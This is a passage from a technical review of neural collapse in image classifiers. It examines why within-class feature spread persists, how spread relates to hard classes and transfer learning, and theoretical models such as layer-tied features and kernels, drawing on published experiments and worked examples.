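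The comparison with other methods also helps to rule out a statistical artefact. Hard classes chosen by the ordinary network's accuracy will include some on which that network was merely unlucky, and any second network will tend to do better on those. But most of the other methods changed accuracy on hard classes by less than a percentage point, so this effect must be small.

Easy classes have few errors left to remove, so gains in percentage points are hard to compare between easy and hard classes. With the ResNet-50 trained from scratch on ImageNet, MR² removed 12% of the errors on easy classes but only 7% of those on hard classes. On CIFAR-100, it removed 9% of the errors on easy classes and 12% of those on hard classes. Most of the accuracy gap between easy and hard classes also remained, falling from 27.8 to 24.0 points on CIFAR-100 and from 35.9 to 34.0 points for the ResNet-50.

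That ResNet-50 is also a weak baseline. After 300 epochs it reached 71.7%, while Cui and colleagues' ResNet-50 reached 77.8%, and even with MR² it stayed 3.6 points behind. MR² might therefore help less with a better training recipe. But it still raised the CLIP network's accuracy on hard classes by about 3 points or more when combined with strong data augmentation, which is some evidence against this.

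Augmentation alone can narrow the accuracy gap about as much. Cui and colleagues added three kinds of augmentation when training a vision transformer on ImageNet, which raised accuracy from 64.2% to 68.9% on hard classes and from 94.0% to 95.4% on easy ones. This improvement probably did not come from features moving closer to collapse, because strong augmentation tends to prevent collapse on the training images.

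Zhu and colleagues tested the parts of MR² separately with the ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100:

| Training loss | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 84.5 | 71.0 | 56.7 | 70.9 |
| Equal target margins | 84.6 | 70.8 | 56.5 | 70.6 |
| Class-specific target margins | 85.1 | 72.9 | 60.4 | 72.8 |
| Compactness loss without the threshold | 85.0 | 72.2 | 57.6 | 71.6 |
| Compactness loss | 85.4 | 73.1 | 58.8 | 72.3 |
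| Class-specific margins and compactness loss | 85.9 | 73.8 | 61.9 | 73.9 |

Giving every class the same target margin did not help, so the differences between classes matter. Class-specific margins alone raised accuracy on hard classes by 3.7 points, and the compactness loss alone raised it by 2.1. Removing the loss's threshold, so that it kept pulling together images that were already close, reduced its gain to 0.9 points. Limiting the widest distances was therefore more useful than pulling harder towards collapse.

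### Effects on the geometry

Zhu and colleagues also tracked the average spread √v_c of easy, medium and hard classes while training a ResNet-50 from scratch on ImageNet. In ordinary training, the gap between easy and hard classes widened steadily. MR² kept the gap smaller throughout, as expected from a loss that penalises above-average distances within a class.

The widening gap is evidence against collapse during this run. If every class had a spread close to zero, the differences in spread between classes would be close to zero too. However, √v_c also grows if the network makes all its feature vectors longer. A plot of √v_c/‖μ_c‖ would show whether the hard classes became more scattered relative to their means.

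MR² also moved the classifier closer to a simplex. On the same unnamed dataset, the smallest angle between any two rows of W was 58.4 degrees with ordinary training and 81.8 degrees with MR². In a simplex, every angle is slightly more than 90 degrees.

In the same experiment, Zhu and colleagues measured how far the predicted probability of the correct class exceeded that of the most probable wrong class. With MR², the average margin rose from 0.236 to 0.435 on easy classes and from 0.093 to 0.289 on hard ones. The difference between the two groups barely changed, from 0.143 to 0.146, so Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that MR² reduces the gap between easy and hard classes holds only for the ratio of the margins.

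### Whether the bound singles out spread

The sum ‖μ_c‖² + v_c, which Zhu and colleagues call "feature variability" on their conference poster, is the mean squared length of the feature vectors of class c. It does not depend on how much of that squared length comes from the class mean and how much from scatter around it. The bound therefore treats a fully collapsed class with a mean of length 10 the same as a class with a mean of length 6 and a v_c of 64, because the sum is 100 for both. Images in the second class typically lie further from their mean than the mean lies from zero.

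Spread may also be only a small part of the sum, about 10% at a relative spread of 0.3285. A class with twice the usual v_c and the same class mean would have a target margin only about 3% larger. Differences in the lengths of the class means could easily have a greater effect. Zhu and colleagues' plots show that v_c is larger for hard classes, but they don't show that the whole sum is larger.

The problem is most obvious for CLIP, which scales every feature vector to length 1. The sum is then 1 for every class, however scattered its features are, and the target margins are all equal. Zhu and colleagues point this out and replace the ordinary length with the L3 norm, the cube root of the sum of the absolute entries cubed. Among vectors of length 1, this norm is larger if a few entries dominate. It is 1 for a vector with a single nonzero entry and 0.31 for one with 1,024 equal entries. It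 doesn't measure how much the images of a class differ, so the target margins behind the CLIP results on ImageNet, where accuracy on hard classes rose from 56.4% to 59.6%, are not based on spread.

They also tried the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute entries. It tends to rank vectors of length 1 in the opposite order from the L3 norm, because it is largest when all entries are equal. Accuracy on hard classes still rose by 1.8 points, compared with 2.8 for the L3 norm. Some of the gain may have come from the compactness loss, which both runs used, but I doubt from this result that the exact target margins matter much for CLIP.

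The bound is too loose to predict error rates on these datasets. No score can exceed Λ times the length of the feature vector, so the correct class can lead by at most 2Λ‖h‖. The right-hand side of the bound is therefore always above 1 unless there are more than 8C³ training images. That would be 8 million images for CIFAR-100, which has 50,000, and 8 billion for ImageNet, which has 1.28 million. A limit above 1 is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 1. The proof also treats the features as fixed and covers only the choice of W, but in most of the experiments the features came from the same training images. The bound can still suggest a useful method, but it does not show that spread causes errors. Even a tight upper bound would not show this, because a class could have a high limit and a low error rate.

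The experiment with MoCo v2 is more informative about causes because its features were fixed, so the spread of each class could not change. MR² used only the class-specific target margins. Accuracy on hard classes still rose by 2.0 points, so hard classes can improve without becoming more compact.

When tested separately, the compactness loss raised accuracy on hard classes by 2.1 points on CIFAR-100, which is the best evidence that reducing the spread helps. Researchers could test the role of the target margins by assigning the same margins to the classes at random. If the hard classes gained as much as before, their larger spread could not be the reason for the gain.

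### The shape of each class's scatter

In *Balanced Data, Imbalanced Spectra*, Kaushik, Liu and colleagues (2024) consider the whole covariance matrix of each class rather than its total spread. The matrix's eigenvalues, together called its spectrum, are the variances along its main directions, and they sum to v_c. Kaushik and colleagues call differences between the spectra of different classes "spectral imbalance".

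They start with two classes whose features follow Gaussian distributions with means m and −m and covariance matrices Σ_1 and Σ_2. A linear classifier with weights w chooses a class by the sign of ⟨w, h⟩. The error rate of class i is exactly

Q( ⟨w, m⟩ / √(wᵀ Σ_i w) )

where Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. The numerator is the same for both classes, so any difference in error comes from wᵀ Σ_i w, which depends on the variance along the direction that the classifier uses.

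For example, let m and w both be (1, 0):

| | Covariance matrix | Total spread v_c | Mean squared length | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First class | diag(0.25, 4) | 4.25 | 5.25 | Q(2) = 2.3% |
| Second class | diag(1, 0.25) | 1.25 | 2.25 | Q(1) = 15.9% |

The class with more than three times the spread has about a seventh as many errors, because nearly all its scatter lies in a direction that doesn't affect the classification. The cube-root rule would still give it a target margin about a third larger. But if one class's covariance matrix is a scaled-up copy of the other's, the class with more spread always has more errors. Total spread is therefore a good guide to which class has more errors only if the classes scatter in similar directions.

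In practice w also depends on the training data. Kaushik and colleagues derive the error of each class for a classifier trained with a penalty on its weights, in the limit where the numbers of images and features grow in proportion. Simulations with 1,000 training examples agreed closely with the theory. They varied the covariance matrices in three ways:

- Scale: multiplying all the eigenvalues of one class by the same factor greatly increased its errors and also increased those of the other class somewhat, because both share one classifier.
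- Share of large eigenvalues: both classes had the fewest errors when one of them had only small eigenvalues, but the gap between them was smallest when their spectra were the same.
- Direction: when each class had large variance where the other had small variance, moving the means apart in some directions helped the class with less variance there more quickly.

The second result shows that equal spread is not always desirable, because making one class more compact can reduce the errors of both classes while making their spreads less equal.

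To see whether this applies to ImageNet, Kaushik and colleagues examined 11 pretrained networks of six types, including ResNets and vision transformers. They computed the eigenvalues for each class from the validation images and compared them with the class's accuracy. For most networks, the largest few eigenvalues were only weakly related to accuracy. Many of the smaller ones had a strong negative correlation with accuracy, averaging −0.69 at its strongest. The eigenvalues roughly followed the curve a·i^(−b), where i is the rank of the eigenvalue. The overall height a had an average correlation of −0.68 with accuracy, but the rate of decay b was not strongly related to it.

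The height of the curve matters more than its steepness, so these results mostly support the simple view that hard classes have more spread. However, scatter along the few widest directions is not the most informative part of that spread. With a correlation of −0.68, spread accounts for a little under half of the variation in accuracy between classes.

Kaushik and colleagues also compared 11 networks with one another. Those with more unequal values of a tended to have a larger gap between their best and worst 100 classes. The correlation was 0.90, but with so few networks, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.65 to 0.97.

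Comparing pairs of networks gives better evidence about the role of spread. Which classes are hard depends partly on the network: between two of the 11 networks, an average of 31% of classes differed by more than 100 places in accuracy rank. Kaushik and colleagues selected the classes for which one network had a lower a than the other, and tested whether its accuracy advantage was larger on these classes than on average. It was significantly larger in 98 of 110 comparisons. Both networks use the same photographs and labels, so wrong labels or difficult images alone can't easily explain this result. It doesn't establish whether spread or misclassification comes first, since a network that has failed to learn what velvet looks like would probably both scatter its features and misclassify it.

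Kaushik and colleagues warn that unequal accuracy may have other causes and that their theory does not explain how training produces unequal spectra. They also avoided training images on which a network might have collapsed, because the spectra would be misleading. In a fully collapsed network, all eigenvalues for every class would be zero on the training images. New photographs of velvet could still scatter more widely than new photographs of ostriches, so the network could have easy and hard classes even if NC1 held exactly.

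## What the remaining spread contains and whether it helps on new tasks

Whether lasting within-class spread is a defect depends on what it contains and on what people use the features for. The evidence so far mostly concerns spread as a possible source of errors. But two photographs of dogs may have different features because the dogs belong to different breeds, and a later task may be to tell those breeds apart.

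### Merged classes

Researchers can find out what the spread contains by training a network on classes whose subclasses they know. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, made such classes by merging the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs. They paired the classes by number, regardless of meaning, so airplanes and dogs became one class, and deer and trucks another. They then trained a ResNet-18 for 350 epochs on the five merged labels, so the loss did not reward separating airplanes from dogs.

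The collapse ratio of the five merged classes fell towards zero, and their means approached a simplex. Airplanes and dogs were in the same merged class, so if collapse were complete, an airplane would be as close to a dog as to another airplane. In the trained network, images from the same original class were still closer to each other than to the rest of their merged class. The original classes had also formed clusters early in training, before the merged classes contracted.

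To measure how much of the original labels survived, Yang and colleagues tried to recover them from the features:

1. Within each merged class, reduce the features to two dimensions with t-SNE, which, like UMAP, tries to keep near neighbours together.
2. Split these points into two clusters with k-means, and use the ten resulting clusters as labels.
3. Train a linear classifier on the full features with these labels.
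4. Test it on new CIFAR-10 images with the original ten labels.

The classifier reached more than 93% accuracy, about the same as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels from the start. The clusters are unlabeled, so Yang and colleagues tried every way of matching them to classes and reported the best result. With two clusters in each of five merged classes, only 32 matchings make sense, so picking the best one can't explain the accuracy. The original classes also remained visibly separate after 1,000 epochs.

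This is compatible with a very small collapse ratio, because a class can shrink and keep its inner structure. Suppose the means of two merged classes are 1 unit apart. Inside one of them, airplanes and dogs form clusters whose centers are 0.02 apart, each with a standard deviation of 0.002 along the line between them. The variance within the merged class is then about 0.0001 and the between-class variance is 0.25, so the ratio is 0.0004. But the midpoint between the two clusters is five standard deviations from each center, so a linear classifier with large enough weights can separate them almost perfectly.

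A DenseNet also kept the original classes apart, but a VGG network mixed them from early in training, and Yang and colleagues do not know why. The step size and weight decay also affected how clear the structure was.

The similarity of the merged classes also matters. Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100's 20 official groups of five related classes. The network's features for bicycles and motorcycles mixed together but were separate from those for buses, pickup trucks and trains. Crabs and lobsters also mixed. When the researchers grouped the 100 classes at random, the classes within each group stayed much better separated. By analogy, an ImageNet network might keep the tigers in "tiger cat" apart from the house cats but lose subtler differences between the house cats.

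In the opposite experiment, they split each CIFAR-10 class at random into two. The features first formed ten clusters and later moved towards 20, but the two halves of an original class stayed closer to each other than to other classes. So the content of the images still affected the geometry when the labels contradicted it.

Yang and colleagues also prove that such structure can arise in a network with one hidden layer. The inputs come from four well-separated Gaussian clusters, and each label covers two of them. After a certain number of training steps, two inputs from the same cluster have much more similar features than two inputs from different clusters with the same label. This happens because the neurons align more with the cluster means than with the noise in individual inputs. But the proof uses a loss that is linear in the output and covers only a period in which the neurons' responses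 are still small, so it doesn't show that the structure survives in the terminal phase.

Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto found that correlation patterns become less consistent during collapse. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier evidence, because two clusters can stay apart while the correlations inside each become less consistent. Their study also used fully connected networks and looked at whole classes, without known subclasses.

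### Variation within species

*BIOCLIP 2* (Gu, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) studied the same question with 214 million images of organisms. The BioCLIP 2 model is a vision transformer that starts from CLIP's weights. Training matches the features of each image with those of a text that gives the organism's names and biological classification. These texts do not include an animal's sex or life stage.

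Gu and colleagues trained versions on 1, 10, 50 and 214 million images and tested them on species in which juveniles look different from adults, or males from females. With more training images, a species classifier that had seen only juveniles became better at recognising adults. Classifiers trained on the same features also became better at telling juveniles from adults. If each species' features had shrunk to a single point, those classifiers could no longer have told the two apart.

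Both can improve together if the variation within species lies in different directions from the differences between species. To check this, Gu and colleagues took the vectors that lead from one variant of a species to the other, such as from juveniles to adults, and computed

ρ = ‖UᵀD‖² / ‖D‖²

The columns of D are these vectors, and the columns of U are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the species means. The ratio is the share of D's squared length that lies within that span. For a single vector (3, 4) and a span along the first axis, the ratio is 9/25, or 0.36. The ratio fell as the training set grew, so the variation became more nearly perpendicular to the differences between species.

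The training loss permits such variation because it depends on an image's features only through their inner products with the text features. Moving the image's features at right angles to all the text features leaves these inner products unchanged. Gu and colleagues prove a version of this for small deviations and species whose features are nearly perpendicular to one another. Similarly, in Xu and Liu's construction, scatter outside the span of the class means left the loss unchanged. Neither result shows that training will preserve the variation. The training set has about 952,000 distinct taxa, far more than the model has feature dimensions, so there is probably no direction at right angles to all their text features. The separation was measured only for the species in the test collections.

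Luthra and colleagues prove a related result that helps explain the right angles. Take images that vary independently in shape and colour, with two equally common values of each. Let d₁ be the distance between the two shape means, d₂ the distance between the two colour means, and θ the angle between the lines that join them. Each shape class contains both colours, so differences in colour add an average variance of at least

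(d₂ cos θ / 2)²

along the line between the shapes. If the shapes are well separated, this variance must be small compared with d₁², and the angle must be close to 90 degrees. For example, if both distances are 10 and the variance along the shape line is 1, cos θ is at most 0.2 and the angle at least 78 degrees. In experiments with synthetic images, Luthra and colleagues found nearly perpendicular directions for shape, size, colour and pattern in networks trained without labels.

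We should therefore expect right angles whenever classes are well separated and large differences remain within them. It is more surprising that the differences in sex and life stage remained, and even became clearer, as BioCLIP 2 got better at recognising species.

The features were also useful for other tasks. Gu and colleagues left BioCLIP 2 unchanged and trained simple classifiers on its features for five tasks, including predicting fish habitats and detecting plant diseases. Average accuracy was 57.5%, compared with 42.7% for the CLIP model they had started from. However, BioCLIP 2 was trained to match images with text, unlike an ordinary classifier. In a smaller experiment with about 10 million images, replacing the text matching with cross-entropy on plain class labels gave worse results on every benchmark.

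### The 20% limit

Hui and colleagues argue that complete collapse would ruin features for some tasks. They consider a network trained on CIFAR-10 with the ten classes grouped into two broad classes of five. If the network collapses on new images too, each new image has one of only two feature vectors. A classifier that uses these features can give only one answer for each vector, so it can identify at most two of the original ten classes, and its accuracy on them is at most 20%.

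If the features can take only K values and the new task has N equally common classes, accuracy cannot exceed K/N. For Yang and colleagues' five merged classes, the limit would be 50%. Their accuracy was 93%, so the network had not collapsed on new images, even though the collapse ratio on the training images was small.

The argument depends on weak test collapse, which Hui and colleagues did not observe in any of their networks. The limit therefore describes an extreme case, and experiments are needed to show whether features get worse as a real network approaches it.

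### Experiments in which more collapse meant worse transfer

Hui and colleagues trained two networks on broad classes and saved copies at different stages of training. They then gave each copy a new last layer and fine-tuned it, training all its weights further on the narrower classes.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Network | three fully connected hidden layers | ResNet-18 |
| Broad classes | odd and even digits | objects and animals |
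| Training images, broad classes | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Narrow classes | 10 | 8 |
| Training images, narrow classes | 500 | 10,000 |
| Test images, narrow classes | 100 | 2,000 |

On both datasets, the copies with less spread on the broad classes ended with lower accuracy on the narrow ones. The experiment is small, though. With 100 test images and an accuracy of 90%, for instance, the standard error is 3 percentage points. The researchers also reported each copy's best test accuracy over a range of step sizes, which favours lucky results. The more collapsed copies had usually trained for longer, so something else that changes during training, such as the size of the weights, could have made them harder to retrain.

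Hui and colleagues left out results for linear classifiers on fixed features because the classifiers transferred much worse than the fine-tuned networks, but Yang and colleagues reached 93% with a linear classifier. The difference may come from how the classes were grouped. Yang and colleagues merged unrelated classes such as airplanes and dogs, while Hui and colleagues put all the animals together. The CIFAR-100 results suggest that networks lose the distinctions between similar classes more easily.

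In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) compared ordinary cross-entropy with many alternative losses and regularisers on ImageNet. Many of the alternatives raised ImageNet accuracy and separated the classes more clearly, but their features, used unchanged for other tasks, gave substantially lower accuracy than those from ordinary cross-entropy. They interpret this as a trade-off in which discarding differences that do not matter for the original classes also discards some that matter for other tasks.

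When Kornblith and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network on the new task, the choice of loss had little effect. They also found that the choice of loss noticeably changed only the last few layers, so the earlier layers apparently keep enough information for fine-tuning to rebuild useful features. In a small experiment consistent with this, Hui and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers on 1,000 MNIST digits and found that the last hidden layer collapsed first and most, and the first hidden layer least.

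### Controlling the amount of collapse

Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, tried to change the amount of collapse directly. They trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes. The main part of each network, the encoder, supplies the features for new tasks. Two extra layers, called the projector, sit between the encoder and the classifier. The projector's weights are fixed in the form of a simplex to encourage collapse there.

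To keep the encoder's features spread out, they scale each feature vector to length 1 and add this penalty:

−average of ln(distance to the nearest other image in the batch)

An image adds nothing to the penalty if its nearest neighbour is at a distance of 1, and adds 4.6 if the distance is 0.01. The penalty grows without limit as two images approach the same point. The researchers also replaced batch normalisation, which rescales features using statistics of the current batch, with a method that treats each image separately.

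They then trained small classifiers on the fixed features for eight other datasets. They also tested how well each network could reject images from unfamiliar classes. The table's last column shows the share of unfamiliar images that pass when the threshold admits 95% of familiar ones.

| Features | Collapse ratio | Accuracy on new tasks | Unfamiliar images admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, ordinary | 0.77 | 50.5% | 94.9% |
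| VGG, encoder | 2.18 | 58.2% | 87.6% |
| VGG, projector | 0.39 | 33.6% | 65.1% |
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 1.11 | 50.6% | 97.4% |
| ResNet-18, encoder | 1.76 | 52.3% | 86.2% |
| ResNet-18, projector | 0.34 | 36.9% | 69.7% |
| Small vision transformer, ordinary | 2.47 | 47.3% | 90.2% |
| Small vision transformer, encoder | 5.77 | 47.4% | 90.9% |
| Small vision transformer, projector | 2.75 | 36.5% | 83.2% |

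Within each divided network, the encoder's features were less collapsed and transferred much better to new tasks, while the projector's features were better for detecting unfamiliar images. Compact classes leave more empty space between them, where an unfamiliar image can stand out. Harun and colleagues conclude that no single set of features is best for both transfer and detection.

The table does not show that the collapse ratio itself determines how well features transfer. The projector differs from the encoder in more than its degree of collapse, because it comes after the encoder and has fixed weights. The vision transformer's encoder had more than twice the collapse ratio of the ordinary network, but nearly the same accuracy on new tasks. The transformer's projector was slightly less collapsed than the ordinary network but scored 11 points lower.

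Harun and colleagues also tested the divided VGG network with batch normalisation kept in place. The encoder had a collapse ratio of 1.40 and an accuracy of 48.0% on new tasks. It was less collapsed than the ordinary VGG network but transferred slightly worse. Switching to the new normalisation raised accuracy to 58.2%, so most of the benefit may have come from this change rather than from the larger spread itself.

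### Why compact classes can help with new ones

Galanti and colleagues argue that collapse can help a network learn new classes from a few examples. They assume that the old and new classes are drawn at random from the same population. If the network makes many old classes compact, it will probably make new ones compact too. In a compact class, even a few images give a good estimate of the class mean, and a new image will usually lie closest to the correct mean.

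Luthra and colleagues summarise the resulting bound for N new classes with m labelled images each. Up to a constant factor, the error of the nearest-mean rule is at most

(1 + 1/m) × (1/N) × Σ (v_i + v_j)/‖μ_i − μ_j‖²

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different new classes. The 1/m comes from estimating the means: the average of m images misses the true class mean by a squared distance of v_i/m on average. With five classes, a v_i of 1 for each and a squared distance of 100 between every pair of means, the expression is 16% for one image per class and 9.6% for five. With unlimited images it is still 8%.

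This bound counts scatter in every direction. An earlier bound that Luthra and colleagues build on treats scatter along the line between two class means separately. One of its terms depends on this directional variance and does not shrink as m grows. The others depend on the total spread and shrink in proportion to 1/√m or faster, because total spread affects the bound only through errors in the estimated means. Large scatter perpendicular to the line between the means therefore adds little error when there are plenty of labelled images, though it can add a lot when there are only one or two per class.

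Koromilas and colleagues report evidence that losses designed for collapse improve transfer. They trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet, then froze the weights and trained a linear classifier on the features for each of eight datasets. NONL is the second of their new losses. The fixed-simplex method, from earlier work, sets the rows of W to a simplex and trains only the features.

| New dataset | Cross-entropy | Fixed simplex | NONL |
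|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 68.0 | 57.2 | 70.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.6 | 83.9 | 90.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.7 | 54.3 | 71.0 |
| Cars | 25.9 | 9.8 | 38.1 |
| Textures | 69.9 | 64.0 | 69.4 |
| Pets | 67.0 | 49.2 | 72.9 |
| Flowers | 81.4 | 58.3 | 85.2 |
| VOC2007 | 67.1 | 60.0 | 68.3 |
| Mean | 67.0 | 54.6 | 70.7 |

All values are percentages of correct answers except for VOC2007, which uses mean average precision. The mean is 3.7 points higher with NONL than with cross-entropy, a relative gain of 5.5%. The Cars dataset accounts for about two fifths of the total gain, but the mean still rises by 2.5 points without it.

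It is less clear that collapse caused the improvement, because Koromilas and colleagues did not report how far these ImageNet networks had collapsed. On CIFAR, the fixed-simplex method produced classes that were more compact than cross-entropy's but much less compact than NONL's. Yet its features transferred 12 points worse than cross-entropy's. Across the three methods, transfer therefore neither improves nor worsens steadily as classes become more compact.

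The Cars result also shows that the NONL network had not fully collapsed on the new images. The dataset has 196 car models, and by the K/N limit, an accuracy of 38.1% requires at least 75 different feature vectors. ImageNet has only about ten classes of car, so the features must encode differences between cars that the ImageNet labels do not describe. NONL may have helped by removing less useful variation, or by improving the features in some other way.

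### When the two sides conflict

The theory of Galanti and colleagues is compatible with the 20% argument because few-shot learning needs compact *new* classes whose means are far apart, while the 20% argument is about compact *old* classes. Making an old class more compact can help or harm few-shot learning of the new classes inside it, depending on whether the differences that shrink are within those new classes or between them.

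For example, suppose a network has learned the class "dog", and the new task is to distinguish two equally common breeds. In the table, v is the variance within each breed, d is the distance between the breed means, and the spread of the "dog" class is v + d²/4. The last column is the quantity from the few-shot bound, which is 2v/d² here and is better when smaller.

| Change in the features | Distance d | Variance v | Spread of "dog" | 2v/d² |
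|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| All differences between dogs shrink tenfold | 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.25 |
| Only the difference between breeds shrinks tenfold | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.51 | 25 |
| Only the other differences shrink tenfold | 2 | 0.005 | 1.005 | 0.0025 |

The class "dog" becomes more compact in all three altered cases, but its breeds become no harder to separate in the first, much harder in the second and much easier in the third. A measure of collapse on the old classes therefore can't predict transfer by itself.

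Collapse is most likely to hurt a new task that gives finer labels to the same images, because everything that distinguishes the new classes is part of the spread within an old one. Hui and colleagues tested this kind of task. Koromilas and colleagues acknowledge that collapsed features may fail to distinguish subclasses, and that their own tests mostly transfer from a large dataset to smaller ones. Collapse on the old classes does not limit performance as directly when the new classes are unlike any old one. Zhu and colleagues found that reducing the largest distances within each class can raise accuracy on the original classes, but this is little evidence about new tasks.

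Whether the remaining spread helps on a new task also depends on how the network is reused. A linear classifier can give large weights to directions in which the features vary only slightly, so it can still use differences that have shrunk. It needs enough labelled images to find those directions, and a strong penalty on its weights can prevent it from using them. The nearest-mean rule does not rescale directions, so it loses more accuracy if the useful differences are small compared with the rest. Full fine-tuning can change the features, which makes the final layer's collapse less important. Kornblith and colleagues found that the choice of loss had almost no effect in that case. Hui and colleagues did find an effect after fine-tuning, but they used far smaller datasets and copies of the network saved at different stages of training.

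These distinctions do not resolve the disagreement between Kornblith and colleagues and Koromilas and colleagues. Both groups trained networks on ImageNet and used the fixed features on other datasets. Kornblith and colleagues found that losses with greater class separation transferred worse, while Koromilas and colleagues found that losses meant to increase separation transferred better. The loss settings may explain the disagreement, since Kornblith and colleagues report that class separation varies dramatically with the loss and its settings. Researchers could compare the two sets of networks by measuring within-class spread relative to the distances between class means, on both the ImageNet classes and the new ones. If NONL made the ImageNet classes more compact without reducing the distances between the new class means relative to the spread within those classes, its better transfer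 would fit both the trade-off and the few-shot theory.

The same approach could show what the spread of ordinary ImageNet networks contains. Researchers could merge the 120 dog breeds into one class, train a network on the merged labels, and test how well a linear classifier recovers the breeds from the network's features. Yang and colleagues' results on CIFAR-100 suggest that the classifier would separate very different breeds but confuse similar ones.

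## Theories in which the spread stays above zero

In the unconstrained features model of Mixon and colleagues and in the mean-field bound, an image's ideal feature vector depends only on its label, so no within-class spread can persist.

A theory that predicts a positive spread needs a term that differs between images with the same label. If the theory also predicts that the spread differs between classes, that term has to vary more within some classes than within others. Researchers have tried the previous layer's features, the input data, the network's depth and the uncertainty of the label.

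### Features tied to the layer before

A layer can change its input only so much. Tirer, Huang and Niles-Weed (2022), in *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse*, represent this limit by a penalty for moving the last-layer feature h_i away from g_i, the feature of the same image one layer earlier. With squared error and balanced classes, the objective is

(1/2N) Σ_i ( ‖W h_i − y_i‖² + λ_H ‖h_i‖² + β ‖h_i − g_i‖² ) + (λ_W/2C) ‖W‖²

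where N is the number of training images, y_i has a 1 for the correct class and zeros elsewhere, and β is the strength of the tie. The remaining spread follows in three steps:

1. At the minimum, the gradient for each h_i is zero, so Wᵀ(W h_i − y_i) + λ_H h_i + β(h_i − g_i) = 0.
2. Collecting the terms with h_i gives (WᵀW + (λ_H + β)I) h_i = Wᵀy_i + βg_i.
3. Average this over class c and subtract the average. All images of the class have the same y_i, so the label cancels and leaves

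h_i − μ_c = β (WᵀW + (λ_H + β)I)⁻¹ (g_i − average of g over class c)

Each deviation from the class mean is therefore a shrunken copy of the deviation one layer earlier. In a direction that W ignores, the shrink factor is β/(β + λ_H). If the earlier features are already nearly collapsed, the factor within the span of the class means is β/(β + √(λ_H/λ_W)). For large β this is close to 1 − √(λ_H/λ_W)/β, the value that Tirer and colleagues prove. With λ_H and λ_W both equal to 0.01, the factors are:

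| Tie β | Within the span | Outside the span |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.990 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.9999 |

The spread vanishes without a tie, as in the unconstrained features model, but some of it survives with any positive β. If every layer worked like the last row, 70 layers would halve the spread within the span and reduce the spread outside it by less than 1%. This loosely fits Xu and Liu's ImageNet network, in which the spread within the span fell during training and the spread outside it grew, although the model does not explain the growth.

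The same matrix multiplies the deviations of every class. If velvet images have three times the spread of ostrich images in one layer, in the same directions, they still have three times the spread in the next. The model can therefore preserve existing differences in spread between classes without being able to create them.

Tirer and colleagues also prove that when the earlier features are far from collapse, the new features have a lower trace ratio than the earlier ones if β is large enough. A very strong tie has the same effect as a short step of gradient descent that starts from the earlier features and keeps W optimal for the current features, and the trace ratio strictly decreases along this path.

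Tirer and colleagues trained a fully connected network on CIFAR-10 one layer at a time, up to ten hidden layers, keeping the earlier layers fixed. Both the collapse ratio and the trace ratio fell as they added layers. They also doubled or removed weight decay in a ResNet-18, either in the last layer or in all the others. According to the formula, a stronger penalty on the features shrinks the spread, while a stronger penalty on the last-layer weights W preserves it. Changing weight decay in the feature layers did have the larger effect, but with cross-entropy, doubling it in the last layer sometimes also brought the network closer to collapse. They suggest that interference between classes, which is weak in their model, matters more in real networks.

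Tirer and colleagues interpret 1/β as the complexity of the part of the network between the two sets of features, but they give no way to calculate β for a ResNet-50. This is the model's main weakness. A suitable β could fit almost any spread, so the model does not predict a value such as 0.3285.

### Shallow networks with real inputs

*Beyond Unconstrained Features* (2024) replaces free features with those of a small network. In the two-layer version, each feature is max(0, ⟨u, x⟩) for an image x and a weight vector u, and training penalises the size of the features. At a collapsed minimum the class means are perpendicular and have no negative entries, so each neuron can respond to only one class. For every class c, there must then be a vector u with

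- ⟨u, x⟩ = 1 for every image x of class c
- ⟨u, x⟩ ≤ 0 for every image of any other class

Adding neurons does not help, because the condition concerns only the images. For example, a photograph and a copy twice as bright violate it. If ⟨u, x⟩ is 1 for the photograph, it is 2 for the copy, so a class that contains both cannot collapse in this network.

The result depends on d, the number of pixel values per image, and n, the number of images per class. If d is at least the total number of images and the images are linearly independent, such vectors always exist. If d is smaller than n, they do not exist unless all images of a class happen to lie on one flat surface that misses the origin. In between, the answer depends on the noise. For two Gaussian classes with opposite means ±μ and standard deviation σ in every direction, collapse occurs with high probability if σ/‖μ‖ is below about √((d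 − n)/(d ln n)), up to a constant. With 1,000 images per class and 1,500 pixel values, this is 0.22. For C Gaussian classes, a d of slightly more than (C + 1)n/2 is enough whatever the noise:

| Dataset | Pixel values per image | Images per class | Pixel values that guarantee collapse for Gaussian classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | about 6,000 | about 34,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 5,000 | about 29,000 |
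| ImageNet | 150,528 | about 1,280 | about 650,000 |

The theorem for two-layer networks almost rules out exact collapse on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but does not settle the question for ImageNet. Deeper networks show the opposite pattern, so the limits of a two-layer network cannot explain why ImageNet is different.

With one more layer, the minimum is collapsed for any dataset in which no two images are multiples of each other, provided the first hidden layer is wide enough. The required width grows at least in proportion to N ln N, where N is the number of training images. For ImageNet, that is about 18 million neurons before multiplying by a factor that depends on the data. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee collapse in a network of realistic width, and it doesn't give the amount of spread that would remain.

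### Kernels

Kothapalli and Tirer (2024), in *Can Kernel Methods Explain How the Data Affects Neural Collapse?*, calculate an amount of spread directly from the data. A kernel Q(x, x′) is the inner product of the features of two images. For balanced classes, the two traces depend only on averages of Q:

- Tr Σ_W = average of Q(x, x) − average of Q over all pairs from the same class
- Tr Σ_B = average of Q over all pairs from the same class − average of Q over all pairs

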